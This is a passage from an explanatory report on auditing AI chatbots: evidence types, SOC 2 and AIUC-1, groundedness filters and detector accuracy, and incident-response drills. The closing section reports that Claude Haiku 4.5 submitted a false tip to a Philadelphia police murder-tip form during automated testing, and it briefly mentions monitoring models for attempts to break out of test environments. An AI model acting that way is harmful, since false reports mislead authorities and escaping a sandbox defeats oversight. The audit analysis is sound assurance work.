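The retailer needs nothing so expensive, but requiring all three kinds of evidence has a weakness, because how the auditor obtains the evidence can matter more than how many kinds there are. Even a level 1 audit can include documents, technical material and tests. The auditor might read the policies the retailer chose to send, look at its screenshots of code and test a copy of the chatbot that it prepared for the audit. That covers all three kinds, but the retailer supplied everything the auditor examined. At level 2, the auditor confirms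 that the model under test is the one customers use and draws conclusions mainly from direct evidence.

### SOC 2 and AIUC-1 together

In October 2026 the AICPA, whose criteria accountants use for SOC 2 reports, partnered with AIUC. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026), a guide for accountants, describes the result as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1 for AI agents. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The AICPA's own magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, also calls it the first of its kind.

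The partners are selling the product, so their use of "first" and "comprehensive" deserves some caution, but the two schemes complement each other. SOC 2 covers the retailer's general controls on customers' data, and AIUC-1 adds hostile tests of the chatbot and requirements written for AI. Combining them also gives accounting firms, which already undergo peer review, a role in auditing AI agents.

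Combining a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1 certification has the weaknesses of both schemes. A buyer still has to find out whether the SOC 2 report is Type 1 or Type 2, which of the five subjects it covers, and whether the AIUC-1 tests used the same version of the product that the accountants examined. If the allegations about Delve are true, a SOC 2 report can be signed without any testing, and adding a second certificate wouldn't fix that. The AICPA has also proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria, with comments open until mid-January, so the SOC 2 part may soon change.

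### When the evidence disagrees

Collecting three kinds of evidence is most useful when they conflict, because a conflict tells the auditor where to look. An auditor who relied on one kind would never see it. The common conflicts have fairly predictable causes:

| What the auditor finds | What it probably means | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The policy promises a safeguard, but the code has none | The promise was never true, or an engineer removed the safeguard later | Record a failure and use the history of changes to find out how long customers went without it |
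| The code contains the safeguard, but attacks succeed | The safeguard is too weak, is switched off in the live product, or doesn't cover the route that the attack took | Trace one successful attack through the logs |
| Attacks fail, but the code has no safeguard | The model behaved well unaided, or the attackers were weak | Treat the safeguard as missing, because the next model may behave differently |
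| Attacks fail and the code is sound, but no policy mentions the safeguard | Somebody chose to build it, and nobody has promised to keep it | Ask the company to commit to it in writing and name an owner |
| The policy and the tests look good, but the code exempts some conversations | The testers never reached the exemption | Test the exempt conversations and count them in the logs |
| The code and the tests agree with each other but not with the policy | The testers took their idea of a failure from the code | Rewrite the tests from the policy and run them again |

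The last row is easy to overlook. If the refund tester had read the payment system's settings first and concluded that the limit was $100 per refund, three refunds of $90 would have looked like a pass. AIUC avoids this by starting with the objective before moving to the settings and the test.

A safeguard that tests well but has no written policy is the hardest case to judge. A policy would make no difference to today's customers, but the audit also has to establish whether the safeguard will keep working. A new engineer who finds an undocumented check slowing down the chatbot has no way to know that anyone depends on it, and may delete it.

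### How the evidence adds up

A simple calculation shows what each kind of evidence can contribute. Suppose an auditor begins with even odds that the retailer's refund limit works, meaning that it holds well enough to meet the policy. Each new piece of evidence multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (chance of seeing the evidence if the safeguard works) / (chance of seeing it if the safeguard doesn't work).

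Most companies with a working limit have a written refund policy, but so do most companies without one, so finding the policy hardly changes the odds. Sound code is rarer where the safeguard is faulty, and a passed test is rarer still. With invented but plausible numbers, the calculation runs like this:

| Evidence | Chance if the limit works | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the limit works, after this evidence |
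|---|---|---|---|---|
| A suitable policy | 95% | 70% | 1.36 | 58% |
| Code that appears sound | 90% | 30% | 3 | 80% |
| A passed red-team test | 80% | 10% | 8 | 97% |

The odds that the limit works rise from even to 1.36 to 1, then to about 4.1 to 1, and finally to about 33 to 1, a probability of 97%. The test alone would have raised the probability from 50% to 89%. Adding the policy and the code, which only takes some reading, cuts the remaining chance of a faulty limit from 11% to 3%.

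The policy contributes very little of this. With only the code and the test, the auditor would have reached 96%. The auditor still has reason to check the policy, because these numbers assume that the retailer has one. If the auditor finds no policy, the ratio is 5% divided by 30%, or one sixth, and the final figure drops to 80% even with sound code and a passed test. A missing policy is much more informative than a policy in good order, and the auditor can't know which it will be without looking. The auditor also needs the policy to decide what the test should count as a failure, which isn't reflected in the calculation.

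If the developer knew the test questions in advance, a faulty limit might pass half the time instead of 10% of the time, because the engineers would have patched exactly the cases they expected. The likelihood ratio of the passed test would then fall from 8 to 1.6, and the final probability that the limit works would fall from 97% to about 87%. The chance of a faulty limit would more than quadruple, although the audit file would contain the same three favourable results.

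Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given whether the limit works, and they often share a weakness. If the engineer who wrote the policy also guided the auditor through the code and suggested what to test, one misunderstanding could make all three misleading. Similarly, AIUC warns that if the whole industry relies on a few auditors or test methods, their mistakes will coincide and produce "correlated false confidence".

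All three kinds of evidence can share a weakness that limits how sure an auditor can be, however much evidence there is. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the auditor examined a different version of the chatbot from the one customers use, and that the evidence would then reveal nothing about the live product. The 97% falls to about 95%, and even perfect evidence about the examined version could not raise it above 97.5%. Near that limit, the auditor should spend the next hour comparing the two versions rather than running another thousand attacks on what may be the wrong one.

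### How long the evidence lasts

The three kinds of evidence also go out of date for different reasons. A signed contract shows what the retailer promised until someone amends it. A code inspection stays valid until the next release or change of settings. A clean red-team test can go out of date even if the product doesn't change, because someone invents a better attack.

AIUC-1 handles this with quarterly tests and yearly reassessments. That schedule is easy to administer, but a product can change many times between tests. If the retailer edits its prompt or settings twice a week, it will make about 26 changes in a quarter. If each change has a 1% chance of breaking a safeguard, there is a 23% chance that at least one will do so before the next test.

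AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board is stricter than a fixed schedule of checks. It recommends a new check after any material change, defined as one that could reasonably alter the risk, the effectiveness of a control, the limits within which the company approved the product, or an earlier audit conclusion. Its examples include changes to the model, prompt, tools and data, as well as several changes that engineers don't make. The retailer might start selling in a new country, double its number of customers, or have an incident or a near miss, or a researcher might publish a new kind of attack.

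The company then has to work out which evidence each change affects. If the model's supplier releases a new version, the auditor needs to repeat the tests, but the new version probably doesn't affect the database rule and certainly doesn't affect the refund policy. If the head of payments leaves, the company has to name someone else in the incident response plan but doesn't need to have the chatbot retested. Raising the refund limit from $100 to $300 affects all three kinds of evidence: someone has to approve the new policy, the auditor has to check the new setting, and the testers have to see whether the chatbot now gives away more money. When a change takes the product outside the limits of its approval, AIUC recommends that the company reconsider whether to deploy it at all before expanding its use.

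This depends on someone noticing the change. E004 in AIUC-1 requires the company to list the changes that need approval, such as a different model, a substantial edit to the prompt or the removal of a guardrail, and to name the person who approves each. It also suggests including any change that moves test results by about 10%. That threshold is too loose for some safeguards, because a change that raised the rate of leaked addresses from zero to one in 1,000 would barely move an overall score.

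Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check according to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, and examine new releases and serious incidents as they happen. Software would monitor settings and the product's behaviour continuously. Brundage and colleagues also want each certificate to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to be downgraded automatically when a material change breaks one of them.

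Automatic downgrading would be harsh if every small edit triggered it, and Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody has yet agreed on how large a change should count. But the retailer could adopt a modest version now by having its software compare, every night, the fingerprints of the live program, prompt and settings with those in the audit report. If they differed and nobody had recorded an approved change, the retailer would mark the affected findings as out of date until someone checked them.

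## Does an installed safeguard work? The groundedness filter

If the nightly fingerprints match, the retailer knows that the groundedness filter its auditor inspected is still running. People in the industry disagree about how much that shows. AIUC-1's control D001.1 calls for evidence of such a filter, which Prediction Guard's *AI grounding verification* (2026) quotes as "code or configuration showing groundedness validation". Prediction Guard, which sells such a filter, argues that running one and logging its decisions produces that evidence. Kvist thinks a filter is no use if it doesn't work.

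Prediction Guard is probably right about what D001.1 requires. The retailer could meet that wording on the day it installs a filter, no matter how many wrong answers the filter misses. D001 also covers labels for uncertain answers and citations that let customers check an answer. Citations help only customers who follow them. The Air Canada chatbot linked to the policy that contradicted its answer, and Moffatt still bought the tickets.

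The quarterly outside tests under D002 check whether these safeguards work. AIUC wants the company to record the tests' scope, their results and any repairs. Neither requirement sets a maximum error rate, so a buyer has to look for the measured rate in the audit report.

### How the filter reaches a verdict

Suppose a customer asks about returning a coat and the model drafts, "You can return it within 90 days, and we'll refund your original card." The policy passage allows returns within 30 days, with a refund to the original card.

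Many filters first split the draft into separate claims, here the 90 days and the refund. The filter in Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* skips sentences that contain no claim, such as "Here is what I found." Splitting helps because a single sentence can be partly right. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) gives the example of a model's statement that a woman was arrested on 26 March and could face 15 years in prison. The source supported the 15 years but not the date.

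The filter then compares each claim with the retrieved passages. It can use an entailment classifier (a small model trained to decide whether one text follows from another) or a general language model, which engineers call a model as judge when it is used this way. Abbes, Prato and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness* that small classifiers matched the accuracy of GPT-4o and ran orders of magnitude faster. Prediction Guard recommends classifiers for live products and judges for offline testing, where a delay matters less. A retailer whose software stops waiting for the filter after 0.8 seconds has a good reason to choose the classifier.

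Either method produces a score. Mulakkayala and colleagues asked a language model whether the source supported each claim and calculated

support score = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No")),

where the two probabilities are the model's own for its next word. The result looks like the chance that the claim is sound, but the researchers warn that nobody has calibrated it. Seven in ten claims with a score of 0.7 need not be sound.

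The company sets a threshold, and claims that score below it fail. A higher threshold stops more wrong answers and also more right ones.

Finally, the software acts on the verdict by blocking the answer and showing a standard message, flagging the answer but still delivering it, or correcting it. Correction can go wrong. Mulakkayala and colleagues' software successfully rewrote the claim about the arrest as "She could face 15 years in prison." But when it tried to replace an unsupported claim about a restaurant's pleasant atmosphere with text from the source, it inserted a complaint about the menu.

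### Two commercial filters

Amazon Bedrock, a service through which companies rent language models, includes a groundedness filter. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the filter gives each answer separate scores for grounding and relevance to the question. In one AWS example, a bank's document lists 23.99% as the charge for late credit card payments. A customer asks about the transaction charge on a credit card, and the model replies 23.99%. The answer is ungrounded even though the number appears in the document, because the document gives it as the charge for late payments, not transactions.

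Bedrock customers can set each threshold anywhere from 0 to 0.99 and set the action to "BLOCK" or to "NONE", which reports a problem but lets the answer through. The filter comes in two versions, Classic and Standard. Classic, the default, treats even reasonable inferences and conversational phrases as unsupported, and AWS states that this version does not support conversational uses. A retailer that installed the filter without choosing a version would therefore get one unsuited to its chatbot. If an engineer later switched to Standard, the next update to the settings would silently switch it back to Classic unless the update specified Standard again.

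Microsoft offers an equivalent filter in its Azure cloud service, and its *Groundedness detection* lists customer-support chatbots among the filter's uses. A fast mode returns only a verdict, while a slower one explains which parts failed. A preview feature can also correct the answer. The filter supports only English, but it accepts text in other languages without a warning. If the retailer ended its exemption for Spanish conversations by sending them to this filter, the logs would show a verdict for every answer, but the auditor would not know whether the Spanish verdicts were accurate.

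Some filters don't block anything until the customer changes a setting. Waxell's *Grounding Policy*, the documentation for another vendor's filter, explains that the filter only warns by default because companies usually need to tune the threshold on real traffic first. This is like the trial mode that engineers forget to turn off, but it is on by default.

### What the policy, the code and the tests reveal

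In its policy, the retailer promises to check every answer before the customer sees it, but sets no limit on how often the check may be wrong. A policy reviewer should therefore ask the retailer for a target, such as the largest share of delivered answers that may be ungrounded, and for the name of the person who may change the filter's threshold.

The code and settings show which version of the filter runs, on which routes, whether it blocks, and what its threshold is. The threshold is hard to interpret without testing. When Mulakkayala and colleagues compared thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 on the same claims, the share of unsupported claims caught rose only from 79% to 91%. The same change might make far more difference on another filter. Even on Bedrock, the two versions of the filter can give the same answer different scores. An auditor can spot an odd threshold in the settings, but has to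 test the filter to know whether the threshold is too low.

A chatbot may stream an answer to the customer, word by word, before the groundedness check finishes. This problem is easier to find in the code than in a test, because a test program that collects only the final text will record a successful block. AWS warns of a similar problem with its relevance check, which may mark a streamed answer as irrelevant only after the user has received all of it. To detect the problem, the tester needs to record the screen while the answer arrives, or the auditor can check whether the software holds back the whole answer until the check finishes.

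Neither the filter nor a careless test can detect that a source is outdated, and the filter can even make a correct answer wrong. In one of Microsoft's own examples, a customer asks for the current interest rate, the model answers 5%, and the source reads, "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The filter changes the answer to 4.5% and drops the date. If the rate has since risen to 5%, the original answer was right and the new one is wrong. Microsoft advises companies to keep their sources up to date. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), which describes a research tool for auditing such systems, acknowledges that the tool can also miss errors when incorrect passages consistently support them.

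Of the three methods, only policy review can compare the returns policy that management signed with the copy in the chatbot's library. Testers should also grade answers against the signed policy, because a test graded against the library would miss the same errors as the filter. Prediction Guard suggests keeping dated versions of the library, which would let an auditor see what the filter compared answers with on any given day. Attackers can exploit the same gap. Microsoft's *AI 103* guidance notes that groundedness detection does not stop someone from planting false material in the sources.

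### How accurate current detectors are

Researchers test these filters, which they call detectors, on answers that people have already labelled as grounded or ungrounded. Recall is the share of ungrounded answers that the detector catches. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold for raising an alarm, is the chance that the detector rates a random ungrounded answer as more suspect than a random grounded one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

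Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, built a benchmark of 3,224 answers from three language models. The reference documents averaged 9,300 characters, and each answer received up to six human labels. The best detector was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a well-written prompt. It caught 82% of the ungrounded answers, but only 60% of the answers it flagged were actually ungrounded, for an F1 of 0.69. On documents longer than 5,000 characters, its F1 was 0.62, compared with 0.50 for a smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task. The judge models in this study date from 2024, and current ones would probably score higher.

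The study also explains why some vendors can quote figures close to 100%. Errors that a model writes on request look different from those it makes naturally, and are much easier to detect. The trained detector reached an F1 of 0.996 on a benchmark of errors written on request, but 0.67 on RAGTruth, a benchmark of natural errors.

More recent results on RAGTruth are better. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) trained a small classifier on a second model's internal calculations as it read each answer. This gave an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89, and combining it with another detector raised the AUROC to 0.92 and the F1 to 0.82. Just asking the second model to judge the answers was much less accurate. The method needs no access to the internals of the model that wrote the answer, so it would work for a retailer that rents its model.

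Good results often don't carry over to new material, which is the bigger problem for an auditor. *RAGScope* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.88 on 14,900 examples when its training and test data came from the same sources. On sources it had not seen in training, the average fell to 0.47. On RAGTruth the AUROC was 0.22, so the detector usually rated sound answers as more suspect than ungrounded ones. Retraining on 25 labelled answers from the new source raised the average to 0.64, no better than a simple word-matching score that needs no training.

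*RAGognizer* (2026) also found that a widely available detector did well on the type of data it was trained on but worse on other types. In *HalluScan* (2026), which tested many combinations of detector and model, the average AUROC ranged from 0.55 on open-domain questions to 0.66 on common-sense ones, although one of the common-sense results was based on only five errors. A vendor's benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of how its filter will handle a retailer's warranty terms, so the auditor needs to test the filter on labelled answers from the retailer's own chatbot.

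### One week of answers

Suppose 3% of the retailer's 100,000 weekly draft answers are ungrounded, and the filter catches 80% of these but wrongly blocks 5% of the grounded ones. It stops 2,400 of the 3,000 ungrounded drafts and lets 600 through. It also blocks 4,850 of the 97,000 grounded drafts. Customers receive 92,750 answers, about 0.65% of them ungrounded.

The filter has cut the rate of ungrounded answers by almost four fifths, a worthwhile reduction, but two thirds of the answers it blocked were sound. As with the grading model in the red-team tests, this happened because sound answers far outnumber bad ones.

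The assumed error rates are not pessimistic. Mulakkayala and colleagues used the best detector from five training runs, and it caught 78.5% of the ungrounded answers in RAGTruth and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ones. Its precision was still 81%, because about a third of the answers in that benchmark were ungrounded. If only 3% were ungrounded, its precision would fall to about 20%.

The 3% is a guess, and it could be too low for harder questions. In *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025), leading models passed only 38% to 71% of the grounding checks on shopping and gaming tasks. Answering from a short returns policy should be easier, and models have improved since.

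Each blocked answer sends a customer to a member of the support staff, whom the manager has to pay. If that costs $5 each time, the filter costs $36,250 a week, including $24,250 for blocked answers that were correct. An engineer who reads the blocked answers will find that most are correct and conclude that the filter is too strict. No one notices the 600 wrong answers that got through until a customer acts on one, for example by trying to return a coat on day 60.

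The same pressure exists outside shops. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed set of defences for government chatbots, estimates that its layers could together refuse 7.8% of legitimate questions. It calls that rate unacceptable and aims for less than 3%. In *EverydayGPT* (2026), a question-answering system with an adjustable confidence threshold, refusals rose sharply once the threshold passed 0.7.

The simplest response is to lower the threshold. The table shows what could happen at different settings, with invented but plausible catch rates for all but the original one:

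| Setting | Ungrounded drafts stopped | Ungrounded answers delivered | Sound answers blocked | Share of delivered answers that are ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 3,000 | 0 | 3% |
| Lower threshold (catches 50%, blocks 1% of sound answers) | 1,500 | 1,500 | 970 | 1.5% |
| Original threshold (80% and 5%) | 2,400 | 600 | 4,850 | 0.65% |
| Higher threshold (95% and 20%) | 2,850 | 150 | 19,400 | 0.2% |

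The lower threshold saves the retailer almost $24,000 a week and lets through 900 more wrong answers. The filter still checks every answer, the policy is still true, and the logs still contain a verdict for each reply. The number of blocked answers falls, which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement in the chatbot. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a filter for AI agents, warns that the share of answers a filter blocks is not an estimate of its error rate. Estimating the error rate requires answers that somebody has labelled.

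Lowering the threshold is sometimes reasonable. The retailer might accept more errors about coat colours than about refunds and deadlines, and could set a different threshold for each. But somebody should approve the change knowing how many more errors it would let through. AIUC-1's rule on approvals might not require that, because a lower threshold neither adds nor removes a guardrail, and the retailer would have to rerun the tests to learn whether it had moved the results by 10%.

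### Testing with the filter on and off

An auditor can determine whether the groundedness filter protects anyone by running the same red-team attempts on the product with the filter on and with it off. An auditor who tests only with the filter on can't tell how much of the protection comes from the filter rather than the model.

The comparison works best when both halves use the same drafts. A model may word its answer differently each time, so separate runs would mix the filter's effect with chance variation. The auditor can save each draft before it reaches the filter and compare it with what the customer would have seen. Mulakkayala and colleagues used a design like this for 916 answers, judging each one before and after three kinds of repair.

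For the retailer, the auditor might send 2,000 randomly chosen real customer questions to a copy of the live chatbot. People who don't know the filter's verdicts then grade every draft against the signed policy. At the rates assumed above, the auditor would find about 60 ungrounded drafts, of which the filter stopped 48, and about 97 sound drafts that it blocked. With so few ungrounded drafts, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 88%. This estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to distinguish the filter from one that catches half of the errors or none.

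If the graders find hardly any ungrounded drafts, the model is doing well without the filter, and the comparison provides little evidence of whether the filter works. The auditor then needs harder questions. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested three commercial products with questions whose answers were missing from the products' document libraries. If no policy mentions repairs, the retailer's auditor could ask whether the shop repairs broken zips. The auditor should report these results separately, since customers may seldom ask such questions. Feeding deliberately false drafts to the filter is a last resort, because Chen and colleagues found that detectors catch invented errors far more easily than natural ones.

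A filter that corrects answers needs a slightly different analysis, because it can also make right answers wrong. Suppose it turns 40 wrong answers into right ones and 5 right answers into wrong ones. McNemar's test, which Mulakkayala and colleagues used, leaves out the answers that stayed right or stayed wrong. It calculates the probability of a split as uneven as 40 to 5 if both kinds of change were equally likely. Here that probability is far below one in a million, so the filter clearly helps.

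The auditor should also measure how much useful information customers lose, because a chatbot that answered every question with "Please see our website" would score perfectly on groundedness. In Mulakkayala and colleagues' study, deleting unsupported claims reduced ungrounded content the most but kept only 64% of the text, while rewriting them kept 80%. People should do the grading, because the measured benefit of deletion in that study was 39, 26 or 4 percentage points, depending on which language model graded the answers.

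Some published comparisons suggest that an installed check may not help much. *HalluDetect* (2025) tested several versions of a legal chatbot built on a small open model. Hallucinations appeared in 60% of conversations without a fact-checker and 50% with one. The reported percentages all fit a sample of 30 conversations per version. If that was the sample size, the difference is three conversations and could easily be due to chance. The study's detector also sometimes raised false alarms because it ignored what the user had said earlier. The retailer's filter could make the same mistake when a customer mentions that she bought her coat in March, since no policy document contains that fact.

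After the audit, the retailer can use the graded drafts to calculate the effect of any other threshold without a new test, as long as the model, the filter and the library haven't changed. This works because moving the threshold doesn't change the filter's score for each draft. A manager considering a lower threshold could see in advance that it would spare about 4,800 customers a week from a blocked answer and give 900 more customers a wrong one.

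## Can an incident response plan be tested before an incident?

An auditor can test a filter repeatedly on the same saved drafts, but can't test the head of payments that way. The retailer's incident response plan depends on her and a few colleagues noticing that something has gone wrong, agreeing that it matters and acting quickly, perhaps on a Saturday night. People disagree about whether any evidence stronger than documents can show beforehand that they will.

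One view is that an auditor should judge an incident response plan as a document. In one afternoon, a careful reader can notice that no deputy is named, a phone number no longer works or the plan is older than the refund tool, all without disrupting anyone's work. A written plan also covers many kinds of incident, while an exercise tests only one. No exercise reproduces a real crisis, with journalists calling and a supplier not answering the phone.

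The opposing view is that an unrehearsed plan only states what a company intends to do. Someone reading it can judge its design but not whether it would work in practice. For example, the retailer may commit to stopping refunds within an hour, but a reader can't tell from that commitment that the engineer on duty lacks permission to stop them.

NIST leans towards rehearsing the response before an incident. Its guide to incident response, Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3 (2025), dropped an earlier four-stage cycle in which a company drew its lessons at the end. It now uses the six functions of NIST's general cybersecurity framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The first three cover preparation. Under the guide, companies should look for improvements continuously, including through tests and exercises. However, the guide is voluntary for private companies, and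 it is about cybersecurity. An AI product inventing a returns period isn't obviously a cybersecurity incident, so a retailer could follow the guide closely and still have no plan for one.

### What AIUC-1 asks for

Three AIUC-1 requirements cover incident response, and the company must document a failure plan for each. E001 is about privacy and security breaches. As worded in CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, it requires the plan to name accountable owners and set out how the company will notify people and remedy the breach, with help from lawyers, publicists or insurers if needed. E002 requires a similar plan for harmful outputs that cause customers significant harm, and E003 requires one for hallucinations that cause them substantial financial loss.

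The retailer has wide discretion over what counts as "substantial", and the C$812 that Air Canada had to pay Moffatt might not qualify. A reviewer should ask the retailer to define the term with a figure and to add up the losses from a single error across all affected customers, because 900 customers who each buy an unwanted $120 coat spend $108,000 in total.

Readers of the standard differ on whether it requires anyone to rehearse these plans. Aguardic describes E001 to E003 as a duty to establish, test and maintain them, and leaves it to the customer to run tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined incident. Open Cybersecurity's *Accountability*, which summarises that part of the standard, mentions only documented plans with notification procedures. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, a company that sells red-team testing, lists security, safety and reliability as the areas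 where documents alone aren't enough. That list omits accountability, the area that contains these three requirements. The wording of the requirements favours the narrower reading, that documented plans are enough. A buyer who sees an AIUC-1 certificate should therefore ask the vendor when it last rehearsed its plans.

### Reading the plan

Besides the approvals, dates and owners that any policy review covers, a reviewer of an incident response plan should check five things.

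The plan needs triggers, the events that set it in motion. These are harder to write for AI than for ordinary computer security. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) found no widely accepted definition of an AI incident, although some laws define narrower terms. The firm sorts incidents into attacks on AI, misuse of AI or data, and failures of the AI itself, such as a model whose answers slowly get worse. A slow decline is easy to miss because no single bad answer looks like an emergency. "Two customers in one day report a returns period that isn't in our policy" is therefore a much better trigger than "a serious chatbot error", since a new member of the support staff could apply it.

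An incident's severity level determines who gets called at night. The guide to AI incidents from the security nonprofit OWASP (2025) includes a severity matrix and factors to consider before declaring an incident. The retailer might put a single wrong answer at the lowest level, the same wrong answer to many customers in the middle, and leaked data or continuing losses at the top. The reviewer can test the levels by making up a few incidents and asking two employees to grade them separately; if the grades differ, the definitions need revising.

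Somebody must have the authority to switch the product off, and Pivot Point Security (2026), a consultancy, puts that decision among the first questions a plan should settle. The reviewer should also ask how much the switch turns off. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that a company unable to see what its AI system is doing may suspend far more than it needs to. The retailer would benefit from separate switches for refunds, for answers on a given topic, and for the whole chatbot. If the only switch shuts down customer support, a manager will probably hesitate to use it on the busiest day of the year.

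A contact list should cover whom to tell, at what stage, and how to reach them. For this chatbot, it has to include the supplier of the rented model. Someone should also have called the numbers recently to check that they work.

Last come notification deadlines, which depend on where the retailer sells and what went wrong:

| Law | What it covers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Breaches of personal data, unless unlikely to put people at risk | Tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware, where feasible |
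| California's data breach law | Specified personal data, such as a name with a social security number, in the wrong hands | Tell affected residents within 30 days of discovery |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents with high-risk AI systems | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents at developers of the most capable models | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

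A leaked home address could trigger Europe's 72-hour reporting deadline but wouldn't by itself trigger California's breach law, which covers a narrower list of data. An invented returns period triggers none of the four, so the retailer has to set its own deadline for telling customers.

Legal deadlines for reporting an incident generally run from when the company learns of it, so a company that notices nothing for a year can still report on time. A plan that only copies these deadlines sets no limit on how long an incident may go unnoticed, and the reviewer should ask for one.

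### A ladder of evidence

An auditor can collect progressively stronger evidence that the plan will work:

1. The plan exists, and someone with authority has approved it.
2. The alerts and the off-switch exist in the live software.
3. Staff have talked through a scenario.
4. Staff have handled a drill that nobody warned them about.
5. Records show how they handled real incidents.

Much of an incident response plan can be software, which an auditor can test before an incident. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, used when testing its models, that monitors for attempts to break out of the test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. An auditor can test all of these steps, but not what the human does next. For the retailer, the auditor would trigger each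 alert on a copy of the chatbot and check that a phone rings. They would also press the off-switch and check whether the chatbot stops in the phone app as well as on the website, and what happens to a refund already in progress.

AIUC-1 covers some of this outside the three failure plans. According to Open Cybersecurity, C007 combines automatic flagging of high-risk outputs with human review within a set time, so an auditor can compare the time of each flag with the time of its review. The pause and stop controls in C009 are for the person using the chatbot. They differ from the retailer's off-switch because a customer who stops her own conversation doesn't protect anyone else.

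A talk-through takes a few people an hour or two. The auditor describes an incident and asks each person what they would do, and the answers often conflict. For example, the head of payments may expect the engineers to switch off refunds while the engineers wait for her order. But people in a meeting room with the plan open tend to assume that they would have noticed the problem, that the right colleague would answer the phone and that the switch would work. A talk-through tests whether staff understand the plan and agree about it, but it gives almost no evidence of how fast they would carry it out.

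An unannounced drill measures how quickly staff respond, because they believe the problem is real. That belief can also lead them to do damage, such as reporting a breach to a regulator, apologising to thousands of real customers or suspending business. At least one person in the company has to know about the drill, intercept any outgoing messages and have the power to stop the drill. Some companies will reasonably decide that a drill on their live product is too risky and run it on a copy instead, which makes the drill less realistic.

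Records of real incidents are the best evidence of how staff respond once they know about a problem, because real incidents involve real customers and real pressure. AIUC has urged the Financial Stability Board to have incidents classified by, among other things, how the company detected them and how long detection took, and to count inadequate escalation as a type of failure. An auditor could ask the retailer to classify its incidents the same way.

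Like the complaints to New York's hotline, though, records of past incidents leave out those that nobody recognised, so they are poor evidence of how well a company detects incidents. In a drill, the auditor plants the fault and knows when it began, so they can check whether and how quickly the company notices it. This is the main reason to run a drill even at a company with many recorded incidents.

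### A drill on the chatbot

Suppose the retailer's plan requires staff to detect a false promise to customers within 24 hours, contain it within one hour of detection, correct the cause within 24 hours of containment, and notify everyone affected within 72 hours of detection.

With written permission from the chief executive, the auditor copies the policy library and changes the returns period in the copy from 30 days to 90. The auditor connects only five customer accounts to this copy, all run by testers. The groundedness filter will pass the false answer because it matches the library, so only the retailer's other defences can catch the error.

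At ten on Tuesday morning, the chatbot promises the first tester a refund within 90 days. The other four get the same promise during the day, one through the phone app. No alert goes off. At ten on Wednesday, one tester complains to customer support and attaches a screenshot. The employee apologises, explains the 30-day rule and files the complaint as an ordinary returns query. The tester complains again in the afternoon, and at 15:40 a second employee realises that the chatbot may be telling everyone the same thing and calls the duty manager.

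The head of payments is on a plane. Her deputy has permission to switch off refunds, but not to stop the chatbot from answering questions about returns. An engineer finds the right setting at 18:05. The results are:

| Step | Plan's limit | Time in the drill | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect, from the first false promise | 24 hours | 29 hours 40 minutes | No |
| Contain, from detection | 1 hour | 2 hours 25 minutes | No |
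| Correct, from containment | 24 hours | 6 hours | Yes |
| Notify, from detection | 72 hours | 30 hours | Yes, but staff missed one of the five customers |

The staff met the notification deadline but didn't notify the tester who used the phone app, because the app's logs don't record which passages the chatbot used. A drill that measured only times would not have revealed this. The reviewer who read the plan would probably have missed it too. They would probably also have missed the deputy's limited permissions, because the plan named a deputy.

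The times also show that the retailer should spend its money on faster detection rather than faster containment. Suppose 40 customers an hour ask about the returns period during a real incident of this kind. Over the 32 hours before containment, almost 1,300 of them would get the false answer. An instant off-switch would spare fewer than 100 of them. An alert that caught the error within an hour would cut the total to about 140, even if containment took just as long. The alert could be as simple as a check each time somebody edits the library, or a nightly comparison of the library with the signed policy if the retailer can accept a delay of up to a day.

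As with red-team tests, passing a drill proves less than failing one. Staff who would miss a limit in three incidents out of ten would pass a single drill 70% of the time, and three in a row 34% of the time. Companies can't run enough drills to make that chance very small. A drill on a Tuesday morning also shows little about how staff would respond on a Saturday night, and staff who have just failed a drill will be unusually alert for a while. The auditor should therefore vary the time and the type of incident, and use drills to find faults rather than to estimate how often the plan will fail.

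### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled out a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to think up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model wrote as someone who might know something about one of the murders. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

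Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, according to the police account in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). It shut down the automated testing process and added a validation step for future tests. It told the police on 7 October and met them the next day. The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

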